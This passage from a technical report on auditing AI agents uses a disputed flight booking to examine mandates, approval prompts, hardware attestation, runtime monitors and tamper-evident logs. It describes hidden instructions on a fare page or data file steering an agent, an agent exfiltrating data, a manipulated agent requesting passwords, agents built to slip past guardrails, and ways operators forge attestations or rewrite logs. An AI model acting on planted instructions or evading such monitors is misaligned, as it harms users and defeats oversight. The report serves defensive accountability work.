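The "cheap" case is probably the most common, because people seldom give their agents exact limits. Under AP2, the assistant drafts the mandate, and the specification doesn't define how it should interpret the user's request, so it can mistranslate "cheap" as it can in a delegation token. Once Ortega taps Confirm, the signature ties Ortega to a figure the assistant chose, whether or not it is legally binding. The standard fields have no place for Ortega's original words, so an investigator could not compare them with the figure. Storing the request with the limits would fix this but reduce privacy somewhat.

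AP2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another for later, so it does not yet cover the agency's order to the airline. The agency could hold a valid mandate from Ortega and still order something else from the airline. AP2 also does not specify how long anyone must keep a mandate or how a bank would obtain one. The agency and the assistant's provider will usually hold the copies of the checkout mandate, and either could benefit from losing them.

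### Asking again before a consequential act

If nobody can write good limits in advance, the system can ask the user for a step-up approval just before the agent does something expensive or irreversible. At 14:02 Ortega's phone might show "Business class, $1,900, no refund. Buy?" Ortega's answer would be much better evidence than a general permission from March. AP2 supports step-up approval by letting a merchant or wallet that cannot confirm a limit ask the user to confirm, and the card issuer can require its own check.

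People stop reading approval requests, as they do with OAuth consent screens. NIST warns of "consent fatigue" and compares it to a known attack on logins, in which an attacker with a stolen password sends approval requests to the owner's phone until the owner presses Yes. An agent that asks for approval too often trains its user to press Yes in the same way, even when there is no attacker.

NIST gives no measurements, but older experiments with computer warnings do. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people respond to the same dialog box repeatedly, then changed a piece of text inside it. With an ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after many repetitions as after few. When people had to interact with the text itself before continuing, extra repetition did not make them less likely to notice the change.

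People do heed some warnings, though. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's security certificate warnings but only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings. The percentages may not carry over to agents, but they suggest that a prompt's design and context strongly affect whether people heed it.

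This favours giving Ortega a few demanding prompts over many easy ones. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of planned actions together, and an open mandate works similarly. The assistant could search and compare freely within the limits and interrupt Ortega only for permission to exceed one. It could then require Ortega to type the price or tap the words "no refund", instead of offering a large Allow button.

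The prompt should also come from a trusted surface rather than the agent's chat window. NIST notes that an agent can request passwords through MCP's feature for asking users questions. A manipulated agent could also describe the $1,900 ticket as a bargain.

An investigator would also want to know how much attention Ortega gave the prompt before approving it. If Ortega tapped half a second after it appeared, and had already seen sixty other prompts that day, the tap is weak evidence of a decision. AP2's payment mandate has an optional field for risk signals that the trusted surface collects, and this field could record the reading time and the number of earlier prompts.

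## Hardware attestation of the software an agent runs on

AP2 requires ordinary program code, with no language model involved, to show Ortega the price and sign the mandate. An agency that receives the mandate can't tell from the signature whether this happened, because a valid signature shows only that some program with access to the private key used it. That program could be the approved one, a modified copy or an intruder's script. The same is true of every signed token, request and delegation record.

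Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that an operator's log can be complete and validly signed even though someone replaced the model or disabled a safety filter, because the software whose integrity is in doubt also writes the log.

Remote attestation is a way to prove to a distant party what software a machine is running. The proof comes from hardware that the operator may own but should not be able to tamper with.

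### Measured boot

Many servers and business laptops contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys and a set of small registers. When the machine powers on, the registers used for start-up hold zeros. Each piece of software then hashes the next piece before running it, and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the chip. The chip does not simply store the measurement. It combines it with the value already in the register:

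new = H(old ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. A real register holds a long value such as a SHA-256 hash, but a toy hash is enough to show the effect. Write the old value and the measurement side by side as one number, divide by 97 and keep the remainder:

| Component | Measurement | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 0012 mod 97 | 12 |
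| Boot loader | 45 | 1245 mod 97 | 81 |
| Operating system | 30 | 8130 mod 97 | 79 |
| Agent program | 64 | 7964 mod 97 | 10 |

If someone alters the boot loader so that its measurement becomes 46, the register ends at 19 instead of 10. That measurement is already in the register when the altered boot loader runs, so the boot loader cannot remove it. It could try to cancel the change by reporting a false measurement for the operating system. This works with numbers this small, because reporting 27 instead of 30 brings the register back to 79. With SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find a false measurement that cancels the change.

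A verifier can learn little from the final value alone, so the machine also keeps a list of everything it measured. Anyone who receives the list can repeat the calculation. If the result matches the chip's register, nobody has removed, changed or reordered an entry. However, the calculation depends on the first piece of firmware, which nothing measures before it starts.

### Quotes and who checks them

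The airline cannot look inside the agency's chip, so it needs a signed copy of the register values. It sends the agency a random number, or nonce. The chip signs the register values and the nonce together, using a key that never leaves the chip. The signed result is called a quote. The chip's manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. Without the nonce, the agency could save a quote from when it ran the approved agent and keep presenting it after switching to different software.

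The IETF's Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) working group gave the parties to this exchange standard names in RFC 9334, published in 2023. The agency's machine is the attester, which produces the evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements that approved software should give, and with the manufacturer's statements about the chip. The airline is the relying party: it receives the verifier's result and decides whether to accept the booking. (RFC 9334 also allows timestamps, or a marker that many machines share for a fixed period, in place of a nonce.)

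Sokolov values the separation between these roles because in an ordinary log the operator's software performs all of them. An airline could run its own verifier, perhaps with the open-source project Veraison, or hire someone to run one, but it should not let the agency do so.

The source of the reference values matters just as much. If the agency supplies them, a match shows that the agency runs the software it said it would run, but not whether that software is good. To learn more, the airline needs either the source code, so that it can build the program and compute the hash itself, or a report from someone who examined that exact version. Every update to the agent changes the hash, so someone has to repeat this work each time. An identity system such as SPIRE can also use a quote, by refusing a certificate to a machine that fails the check.

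### Trusted execution environments and GPUs

Measured boot records what a machine loaded, but it doesn't stop an administrator from changing the agent's memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area whose contents the processor shields from the rest of the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as separating the roles of the cloud company that runs the chip, the chip maker that secures it, and the customer who controls the data.

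Intel's older design, SGX, protects part of a program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Even the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, should not be able to read or change a protected one. The hardware measures the virtual machine as it launches and can later produce a signed report containing that measurement. The airline therefore needs to trust the code inside the TEE and the chip's protections, but not every program and administrator on the agency's server.

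A large language model usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs) rather than the main processor. NVIDIA's H100 and later designs have a confidential mode in which the GPU produces its own attestation. If the agency hosts its own model, the airline's verifier would therefore check two reports, one for the virtual machine that contains the agent and one for the GPU. It would also have to confirm that the two chips are in the same computer, because a GPU report can come from a different machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke the processor's attestation, then presented such a report as their own and passed the check while running everything without protection.

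### What the measurement covers

"Attested" can describe anything from a machine with genuine firmware to a machine with a known model and known instructions.

| Part of the agent | How an attestation can include it | How often it does |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and operating system | Measured boot, or the TEE's launch measurement | Routinely |
| Container or virtual machine image | The machine hashes the image before starting it | If the operator sets this up |
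| The agent's own code | As part of the image | Unless the operator loads it later |
| System prompt and list of tools | The agent program hashes the text and adds it to the evidence | Less often, since operators edit them frequently and keep them private |
| Model weights | The machine hashes the files as it loads them | Only in some systems that host their own model |
| A model called over another company's interface | Nothing on the operator's machine can measure it | Not at all |

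The agency can keep its prompt private and include only the prompt's hash in the evidence. The airline learns nothing about the prompt from the hash at the time of booking, but if a dispute follows, an investigator can demand the prompt and use the hash to check that the agency handed over the right one.

The last row is a much bigger problem, since so many agents rely on a provider's model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests such an agent, which calls GPT-5.1 over the network. The attested code can fix which provider the agent calls and check the provider's certificate, so a verifier can be fairly sure that the question went to the right company but has no evidence of which model answered. To supply that evidence, the provider would have to attest its own servers and attach proof to each answer. Until providers do this,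 an attestation from the agency would usually cover everything except the model, which is the component most likely to have dropped "refundable".

### Tying an order to a quote

A quote describes a machine, but Ortega's dispute is about an order. TPM quotes have a spare field that the requesting program can fill, and TEE reports have a similar one. The agency can use this field to connect the two:

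1. The agency's agent prepares an order, and the airline sends a nonce.
2. The agency's machine computes *q* = H(H(order) ‖ nonce).
3. The chip signs a quote that contains *q* and the current register values.
4. The airline's verifier checks the signature, recomputes *q* from the order it received and compares the registers with the reference values.

If the agency later produces an order that does say "refundable", its hash will not match the one in the quote. The airline can't substitute another order either, because it doesn't have the chip's key.

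With a TPM, step 3 does not prove that the agent wrote the order. A TPM signs a quote for any program on the machine that has permission to request one, whatever is in the spare field. An agency employee could type an order by hand and get a valid quote for it. The quote would show that the approved agent was installed, and the airline would wrongly conclude that the agent had written the order. A TEE can avoid this if the measured program is the only one that can request a report from inside, and if its code puts a hash in that field only for orders it has handled itself. The airline again needs the source to check that the code does this.

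Sokolov tried the TPM version on a single workstation. The setup had a simulated start-up, with one register carrying a value that stood for the model, and an invented record of an agent's action. There were four cases:

| What Sokolov did | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Kept the approved state and answered a fresh nonce | Attested |
| Changed the value that stood for the model | Contested: the signature was valid but the registers were wrong |
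| Replayed the first quote in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Presented a forged outcome with the first quote | Rejected, because the hash did not match |

"Contested" is the most useful of these for an investigator, because it is positive evidence that the machine was not in the state the operator claimed. Sokolov pairs this verdict with a separate one on whether the action was authorised. An action can be both authorised and contested, for example if Ortega's mandate was in order but the agency had secretly changed the model. The experiment kept the authorisation constant and varied only the machine's state.

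The security chip was an emulator, a program that imitates a TPM. Whoever controls the workstation also controls the emulator and its keys, so Sokolov presents the result as a test of the protocol, not of hardware security. The verifier was also a minimal stand-in, and the test did not hash an actual model. The verdicts were largely predictable, since each follows from how hashes and signatures work. Practical questions remain open, such as how to measure a very large model at start-up and who keeps the reference values up to date.

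Rerunning the agent would not settle the matter either, because a language model's output is usually partly random. An investigator who gave the same model Ortega's request might get a different order. Sokolov notes that repeating the run exactly would require a record of the random number generator's state and the same numerical software, because parallel processors can round the same sum differently.

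### Attesting a check instead of the whole agent

Most companies do not want to publish their agent's code. Jin and colleagues therefore attest a guardrail instead, a separate program that inspects the agent's inputs and outputs and can block them. The guardrail and its wrapper are open source, while the agent's code stays private.

The TEE measures the wrapper and guardrail when they load. The developer's agent is loaded afterwards as secret data, and the wrapper passes every message to and from the agent through the guardrail. For each answer, the TEE signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the question and answer. A user can build the open-source code, compute the expected measurement, and compare it with the signed one. This shows that the answer came through that guardrail, without revealing anything about the agent.

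The team built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They simulated a dishonest developer who modified the guardrail, altered the signed document or changed the answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts. Running the guardrail and generating the answer took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. Signing added about a tenth of a second and verification about 5 milliseconds. The total delay was about one second with a guardrail that looks for harmful content and about five seconds with one that checks facts, which someone chatting with an agent would probably tolerate. The developer might object to the price of the server, which was $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, mainly because the enclave must hold its whole system in memory.

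Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test. A malicious developer can also study the public code and design an agent that gets past the guardrail. If the wrapper has a flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text, such as a prompt, after the measurement.

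Those weaknesses are worst when the guardrail is a language model that judges whether something is harmful. The flight case could use a far simpler check, a short public program that compares each order with the customer's signed limits and refuses to send it to the airline if the cabin, price or refund condition differs. A dishonest agency would have little to trick, provided that every order had to pass through the program. The airline would not need to know which model the agency uses, so it would matter much less if nobody could measure that model.

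### Attesting what the agent does

An agent's conduct also depends on what it reads, which a hash of its code does not capture. In November, Li, Niu and colleagues proposed AEGIS, a system for attesting an agent's behaviour on shared scientific supercomputers (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). They worry that an agent with valid credentials could open a data file, follow instructions an attacker hid there, and send private data to the attacker through its normal connection to a language model.

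Each job comes with a signed profile that specifies which files the agent may open, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system's kernel tracks the agent's requests to open files, connect to the network and start programs. Once a second, the monitor signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it or end it.

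On a real server, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each. The median delay was half a second, mostly because the test started each attack midway through a one-second interval. By the time of detection, the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time, and six ordinary workflows with 42 actions produced no false alarms. These results are good, but the set of attacks was small and the researchers built it themselves. In a separate controlled test, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks without its list of known injection patterns, and a policy that checked only file paths caught none.

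Ortega's ticket would probably have passed AEGIS's checks, because the agency's agent used a permitted tool to contact a permitted airline and sent an ordinary amount of data. The word was missing from the order itself, and AEGIS does not check the contents of orders.

"Attestation" also means something weaker here than in the TPM and TEE designs. Software signs the evidence, and Li and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the kernel, the monitor or the job scheduler. That assumption is reasonable for a computing centre that wants to catch a hijacked agent on its own machines. An airline could rely on such evidence from the agency only if hardware attestation covered the kernel and the monitor.

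The Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design from September (NVIDIA, 2026), moves the monitor to separate hardware. The monitor, a program called Sentry, runs on a network processor on the agent's only path to the model. It records the agent's tool use and the policy decisions made about it. An agent that broke out of its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in, would still have to get past a second processor to reach the record. However, the operator would normally own both processors.

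### Attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that the chip reports honestly on its software. In autumn 2025, three attacks broke that assumption with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes one from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM with colleagues in Britain, gives its cost as under 50 euros. The WireTap researchers then extended their work to newer memory and processors, and called the result TEE.fail. Three more attacks followed in 2026:

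| Attack | Target | Equipment | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key that signs attestations | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under $50 | Read and changed memory that SGX protects, and got past SEV-SNP's defences | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key and forged reports; took signing keys from a protected AMD machine | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
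| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | On TDX, let a rogue virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one | The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | A device such as a graphics card; no interposer | Read and changed protected memory and forged reports | AMD: firmware dated August, with updates for server makers due in December |
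| Skyfall (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | None | Read secrets, including a disk-encryption key | AMD: processor update dated August, with updates for server makers due in November |

An investigator who checks only the signature cannot detect a forged attestation report. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers produced a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) also demonstrates a way to produce a valid report that contains a false measurement.

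Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks of this type are outside what their products promise to stop. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update cannot change how Intel's current processors encrypt memory. They therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

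That policy makes sense for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and mostly fears remote intruders. Accountability is more demanding, because whoever has access to the machine may be the party under suspicion. If the agency keeps its own server in a back room, it could forge an attestation with a few hundred dollars of equipment and a skilled technician. If it rents from a cloud company, it would need help from someone inside the data centre. An attestation is therefore much stronger evidence against a tenant than against the machine's owner.

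Mior and Skyfall weaken even physical security as a defence, because neither attack needs an interposer. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), both require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the machine's start-up firmware. A cloud company has that control, as does an agency with its own server, but an ordinary tenant does not. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, but it was tested on only one processor, from AMD's latest server generation.

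AMD can fix these two flaws with updates, so an investigator would want to know which firmware version the machine was running on the day of the booking. Whoever saves the attestation should also save the chip's model and firmware version. A report that looked sound in July may deserve less weight if the machine turns out to have lacked the August firmware.

The best available defence against physical attacks is knowing where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues say that operators of TEE networks have begun to check that a chip is in a recognised cloud, or to accept only individually listed processors in secure buildings. This probably works, but it requires trusting the people who guard the buildings, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

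### The chip maker, the location and the time

Attestation always depends on a signature from a company that users must trust. Sokolov acknowledges that it shifts trust to the hardware maker and the verifier rather than removing the need for it. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's SGX and TDX both depend on one signing component from Intel, which is why a single stolen key did so much damage. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon designs the isolation, runs the servers and signs the attestations, so the three roles that Schneier distinguishes are reduced to two. Amazon's signature gives a lot of assurance to a user who distrusts a small agency, but none to a user who distrusts Amazon.

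An attestation also identifies software better than it identifies a machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker who has compromised one machine could divert a connection meant for another, so that the client checks evidence from the intended machine but encrypts its data to the compromised one. The researchers examined seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this attack. Affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

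In the flight case, the airline might verify the agency's well-run server while the airline's messages went to a compromised one. Putting the order's hash in the attestation quote helps in a later dispute because the evidence then covers the order. But it doesn't stop the compromised machine from reading Ortega's details.

The last difficulty is that the measurements in a quote may be months old, even though a nonce shows that the chip signed the quote recently. If the agency's server last restarted in March, a quote from 14:02 on the day of the booking describes what the machine loaded in March, plus anything its software has added to the registers since. An intruder who exploited a bug in the running agent might not have loaded a new file, so the registers might not have changed.

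Operators can narrow this gap. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can measure files as programs open them, and Keylime, an open-source system, repeatedly requests new quotes from machines. The agency could also start a fresh virtual machine for each booking, so that the measurement would be minutes old at most, although this would add some delay and cost.

Measurements, whenever they are taken, cannot capture everything that affects an agent, because much of it is text that arrives while the agent is working. If a fare page contained a hidden instruction to prefer business class, the agent would read it as data, and its code, model and standing instructions would not change. The airline would receive the same valid attestation quote with the $1,900 order as with the correct one.

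## Logs that reveal later changes

If a hidden instruction on a fare page steered the agency's agent, the only trace may be in the agency's own log of what the agent read. The agency could edit that log before anyone asked to see it. Hashes can make such an edit detectable, but they can't prevent it or show that the original entry was accurate.

### Chaining three records

Suppose the agency keeps three records of Ortega's booking: the order its agent received, the order its agent sent to the airline, and the airline's confirmation. In a hash chain, the agency hashes each record together with the hash before it:

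h(*i*) = H(h(*i*−1) ‖ record *i*)

A TPM does the same with its registers, so we can reuse the toy hash, the remainder after dividing by 97. A two-digit number stands for the text of each record, and the chain starts from 0.

| Record | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Received from the assistant: economy, refundable, under $400 | 31 | 0031 mod 97 | 31 |
| 2. Sent to the airline: any ticket under $2,000 | 58 | 3158 mod 97 | 54 |
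| 3. Received from the airline: business, non-refundable, $1,900 | 26 | 5426 mod 97 | 91 |

Record 2 embarrasses the agency, so suppose an employee changes it to "economy, refundable, under $400". The number for the new text is 17, so anyone who repeats the calculation gets 3117 mod 97 = 13, but the log still has 54. If the employee replaces the 54 with 13, the next calculation gives 1326 mod 97 = 65, but the log still has 91. Each replacement moves the mismatch to the next record, so to hide the change, the employee has to replace every hash from the altered record to the end of the log.

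That is easy with three records, and a computer could do it for three million in seconds. Signing the latest hash stops an intruder who lacks the agency's private key, but not the agency itself. The agency can rewrite record 2, recompute the hashes as 13 and 65, sign the 65, and hand over a chain that passes every check and contains no evidence that the old one ended in 91.

So the 91 has to be somewhere the agency cannot change it. The agency could send it to the airline, publish it where others keep copies, or have an independent party sign it along with the time. If the agency later produces a chain of the same three records that ends in 65, anyone who kept the 91 can show that the log has changed.

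The agency can still rewrite anything it has added since it last published a hash. If it publishes one every hour, on the hour, it can alter a 14:02 booking until 15:00. Ortega probably won't complain for weeks, so that delay does little harm in this dispute. It would matter more if Ortega had cancelled a minute before the purchase, because the agency would know about the problem while it could still alter the record.

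### Merkle trees and witnesses

Checking one record in a long chain is slow. To check record 2 against the latest hash, the airline has to repeat every later step, which requires all the later records or at least their hashes.

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one value remains. That value is the root. With eight records, the tree looks like this:

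```
                     root
              /                \
          h(1-4)              h(5-8)
         /      \            /      \
     h(1-2)    h(3-4)    h(5-6)    h(7-8)
     /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Say the airline has the root and wants proof that record 2 is in the log. The agency sends record 2 and the hashes h1, h(3-4) and h(5-8). The airline hashes record 2 to get h2 and combines it with h1 to get h(1-2). It combines that with h(3-4) to get h(1-4), and then with h(5-8) to get the root. If the result matches the root it already had, record 2 is in the log exactly as the agency presented it. The three hashes the agency sent are called an inclusion proof, and they don't reveal the text of any other record.

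Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a full tree of *n* entries contains log₂ *n* hashes. For a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, that is 20 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the proof takes 640 bytes. Doubling the log to about two million entries adds 32 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an outside party saw the log when it held four records, so the root it remembers is h(1-4). The log now holds eight. The agency sends the new root and h(5-8), and the outsider combines h(5-8) with the remembered value. If the result is the new root, the first four records haven't changed. If the agency had rewritten record 2, it could not feasibly find a hash that made the old value lead to the new root. (Logs of other lengths need a few more hashes.)

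The agency could also cheat by keeping two trees, with the real record 2 in one and the false record in the other, and showing one root to the airline and the other to Ortega. Both trees would pass every test. Engineers call this equivocation, and nobody can detect it without comparing the roots.

Independent witnesses do this comparison. A witness keeps the last root it signed, requires a consistency proof before signing a newer one, and never signs two different roots for a log of the same length. Suppose the airline and Ortega each accept a root only if three of five known witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of three share at least one witness, so the agency would need a dishonest witness to get them to accept conflicting roots. Witnesses see only hashes, not the bookings, so they are inexpensive to run but can't tell whether a record was true when the agency wrote it.

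### A log on the user's own machine

Ortega's assistant may run on a laptop, where no company keeps a log. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware. Zhang also built a program, PunkGo, to keep one.

The agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks whether the agent has permission and enough budget left. PunkGo then adds an entry to a Merkle tree and returns the entry's position and hash. The owner can list actions that must wait for approval. If Ortega had listed purchases, PunkGo would have logged both the request to buy the $1,900 ticket and Ortega's answer. When the owner refuses a request, the agent loses 20% of the budget that the action would have used, which discourages it from sending its owner too many requests.

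On a desktop computer, the median time to process an action was 1.3 milliseconds or less, and PunkGo handled about 390 to 450 actions a second. Zhang also measured inclusion proofs as the log grew:

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size | Median time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 128 bytes | 0.03 ms |
| 100 | 7 | 224 bytes | 0.16 ms |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes | 1.4 ms |
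| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes | 19 ms |

The sizes follow the formula, but the times grow much faster than they should because PunkGo loads every hash in the log before selecting the few it needs. It also does this whenever it adds an entry, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. The speed tests all began with an empty log. An agent that takes a thousand actions a day would add 10,000 entries in ten days, so PunkGo needs Zhang's proposed fix of loading only part of the tree before anyone uses it for long.

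To test whether PunkGo detects tampering, Zhang submitted five actions and then edited the third directly in the database. The record's hash changed, and the inclusion proof no longer matched the original root. But somebody with full control of the computer, such as the owner of a personal laptop, could stop PunkGo, edit the database, rebuild the tree and present a new root. Zhang excludes that attacker from PunkGo's guarantees.

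PunkGo can therefore protect Ortega from the assistant, but its log would not persuade an airline that suspects Ortega unless the laptop had sent its roots to an outsider while recording the log. PunkGo can already export signed roots in a standard format, but Zhang has not built the service that would publish or compare them.

An investigator would also miss the actions that PunkGo refused, because it doesn't log them. Three refused attempts to buy business class would be useful evidence that something had steered the assistant. Zhang defends the omission partly by arguing that every attempt uses up some of the agent's budget. But in the sequence Zhang describes, PunkGo checks permission before it deducts anything, so a forbidden attempt appears to use none of the budget. Zhang does suggest logging refusals as an option.

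### Certificate Transparency

Website certificates have had public logs of this kind for more than a decade. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued themselves a certificate for Google's domains, and nobody noticed for weeks. Browsers trusted DigiNotar, and its signature on the certificate was valid, so checking signatures could not expose the intruders' certificate.

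Under Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published as RFC 6962 in 2013, certificate authorities submit their certificates to public Merkle-tree logs. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Major browsers now reject certificates that lack such promises, which makes unlogged certificates nearly unusable. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Google did this in September 2015 and found that Symantec, then a large authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. According to Zhang, the system now protects billions of certificates.

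Certificate Transparency works partly because browsers force certificate authorities to use its logs. A log of agents' actions would also need someone to enforce its use, which is harder to arrange. An airline, for example, could enforce it by refusing any order that arrives without proof that it was logged.

Bookings are also private, unlike certificates, so a log of them would normally hold only hashes. Ortega could not search it for unwanted tickets the way Google searched for certificates. Ortega could use it only to check that a record obtained from somebody was the original.

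### SCITT

The IETF's general design for such logs is SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. It grew out of efforts to track where software and other goods come from, but its logs can accept signed statements about almost anything.

In the flight case, the agency would sign a statement containing the hash of its order to the airline and submit it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its own rules, such as whose statements it accepts. It then adds the statement to the log, and signs and returns a receipt containing the inclusion proof. The agency stores the statement and receipt together, and an investigator can check them months later without contacting the log.

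A receipt can also show that an agent signed before its short-lived certificate expired. If an independent log registered the signed order at 14:03 and the certificate expired at 15:00, the agent must have signed in time. The timestamp has to come from the log or a witness, because the agency could falsify its own.

The operator of a transparency service can be dishonest, or an intruder can compromise the service. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore advise anyone worried about this to register records with several services and check that the services agree.

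### Who should keep the record

Kühlewind and Birkholz use SCITT as one part of their audit architecture, the September 2026 draft that contains the flight dispute. They want the user, the agent and the service each to produce records of their own conduct, because a single central observer would be one more party that everybody had to trust. The draft defines four types of record:

| Type | What it captures |
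|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals, and conversations between agents |
| Action | What happened at the point where an action took effect |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits |
| Authorisation transition | Each change in what an agent may do, such as a grant, an extra approval, a cancellation or an expiry |

The fourth type, the least familiar, exists because permissions can change during a long job. In the draft's example, an agent that can read a calendar gains permission to write to it after the user approves. An investigator who puts these changes in order can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any given moment.

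Kühlewind and Birkholz want an independent auditing service to put the records into a common format, sign them with its own key and register them with a transparency log. They argue that an agent's own records can be useful to its operator but cannot alone give outsiders non-repudiation. The agency's agent could leave out an awkward detail or describe the order it meant to send rather than the one it sent, and a log would preserve either error. A separate recorder that observes the actual message has less opportunity and less reason to misreport it.

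The draft also allows simpler arrangements. The program that runs the agent may double as its recorder, but this makes it easier for the two to collude, so the records should go to a transparency log. Alternatively, each agent can keep its own store and send copies to the other agent over their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in each operator than an outside store would. Exchanging copies is probably still much better than keeping separate logs, since the agency could not quietly rewrite a record that the airline already had.

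The draft is unclear about who writes action records. One passage assigns them to the agent, while others assign them to tools and services, which record the request as they received it, "not as reported by the Agent". The final format should specify who writes them, because an airline's record of an order would be far better evidence against the agency than the agency's own record.

Agents could pass along the job's shared trace identifier and the pointer to the previous record in web request headers or access tokens. If the agency's agent left them out when it called the airline, the signatures would still verify, but an investigator would have to match the agency's records to the airline's by hand.

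### Rebuilding the flight dispute

Suppose every party did its part and the records of Ortega's trip share the trace identifier "trip-8841". Leaving out signatures and times, they might look like this:

| Record | Points back to | Type | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | Nothing | Interaction | Ortega asks for a Friday flight: economy, refundable, under $400 |
| auth-1 | int-1 | Authorisation transition | Ortega approves, and the assistant may now book within those limits as well as search |
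| del-1 | auth-1 | Delegation | Assistant to agency's agent: economy, refundable, under $400 |
| del-2 | del-1 | Delegation | Agency's agent to airline's agent: any Friday ticket under $2,000 |
| act-1 | del-2 | Action | Airline sells a non-refundable business ticket for $1,900 |

An investigator works backwards from the ticket. The airline sold something that del-2 allowed, so it followed its instructions. Del-1 matches Ortega's request, but del-2 allows far more than del-1, so it was the agency's agent that dropped the limits.

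The other explanations would have left different records. If the assistant had dropped the limits, they would already be missing from del-1. If the airline's agent had ignored them, del-2 would include the limits and act-1 would violate them. If Ortega had wanted business class and regretted it, int-1 would contain the request.

Suppose the agency responds with a version of del-2 that includes all three limits. The log contains a hash of del-2 registered on the day of the booking, and the new version's hash doesn't match it, so the agency must have written the new version afterwards.

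A more careful agency would have registered a false del-2 from the start, with the limits included, while sending the airline an order without them. The log can't reveal this. The airline's record of the order would contradict the agency's, but both would be properly registered, and the investigator couldn't tell from the log alone which was correct. If the airline had kept the order with the agency agent's signature on its contents, the signature would show which record was correct.

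Log positions show the order in which entries reached the log, which may differ from the order in which the actions happened. If Ortega's cancellation is entry 5,010 and the purchase is entry 5,012, the cancellation was logged first, but the purchase may still have happened first if the airline was slow to register it.

Kühlewind and Birkholz list several problems that their design does not solve. A hostile service could refuse to record what happened on its side. If the airline kept no record of the sale, the trail would end at del-2, and the investigator could not tell whether the airline had followed its instructions. The operators of all the roles could also collude by agreeing on a false story and registering it on time. Nor does the design address whether the model behind an agent is aligned, meaning whether it pursues what its user wants. The records are for establishing afterwards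 what happened, and using them to block a bad purchase in progress is outside the draft's scope.

### Standing at the IETF

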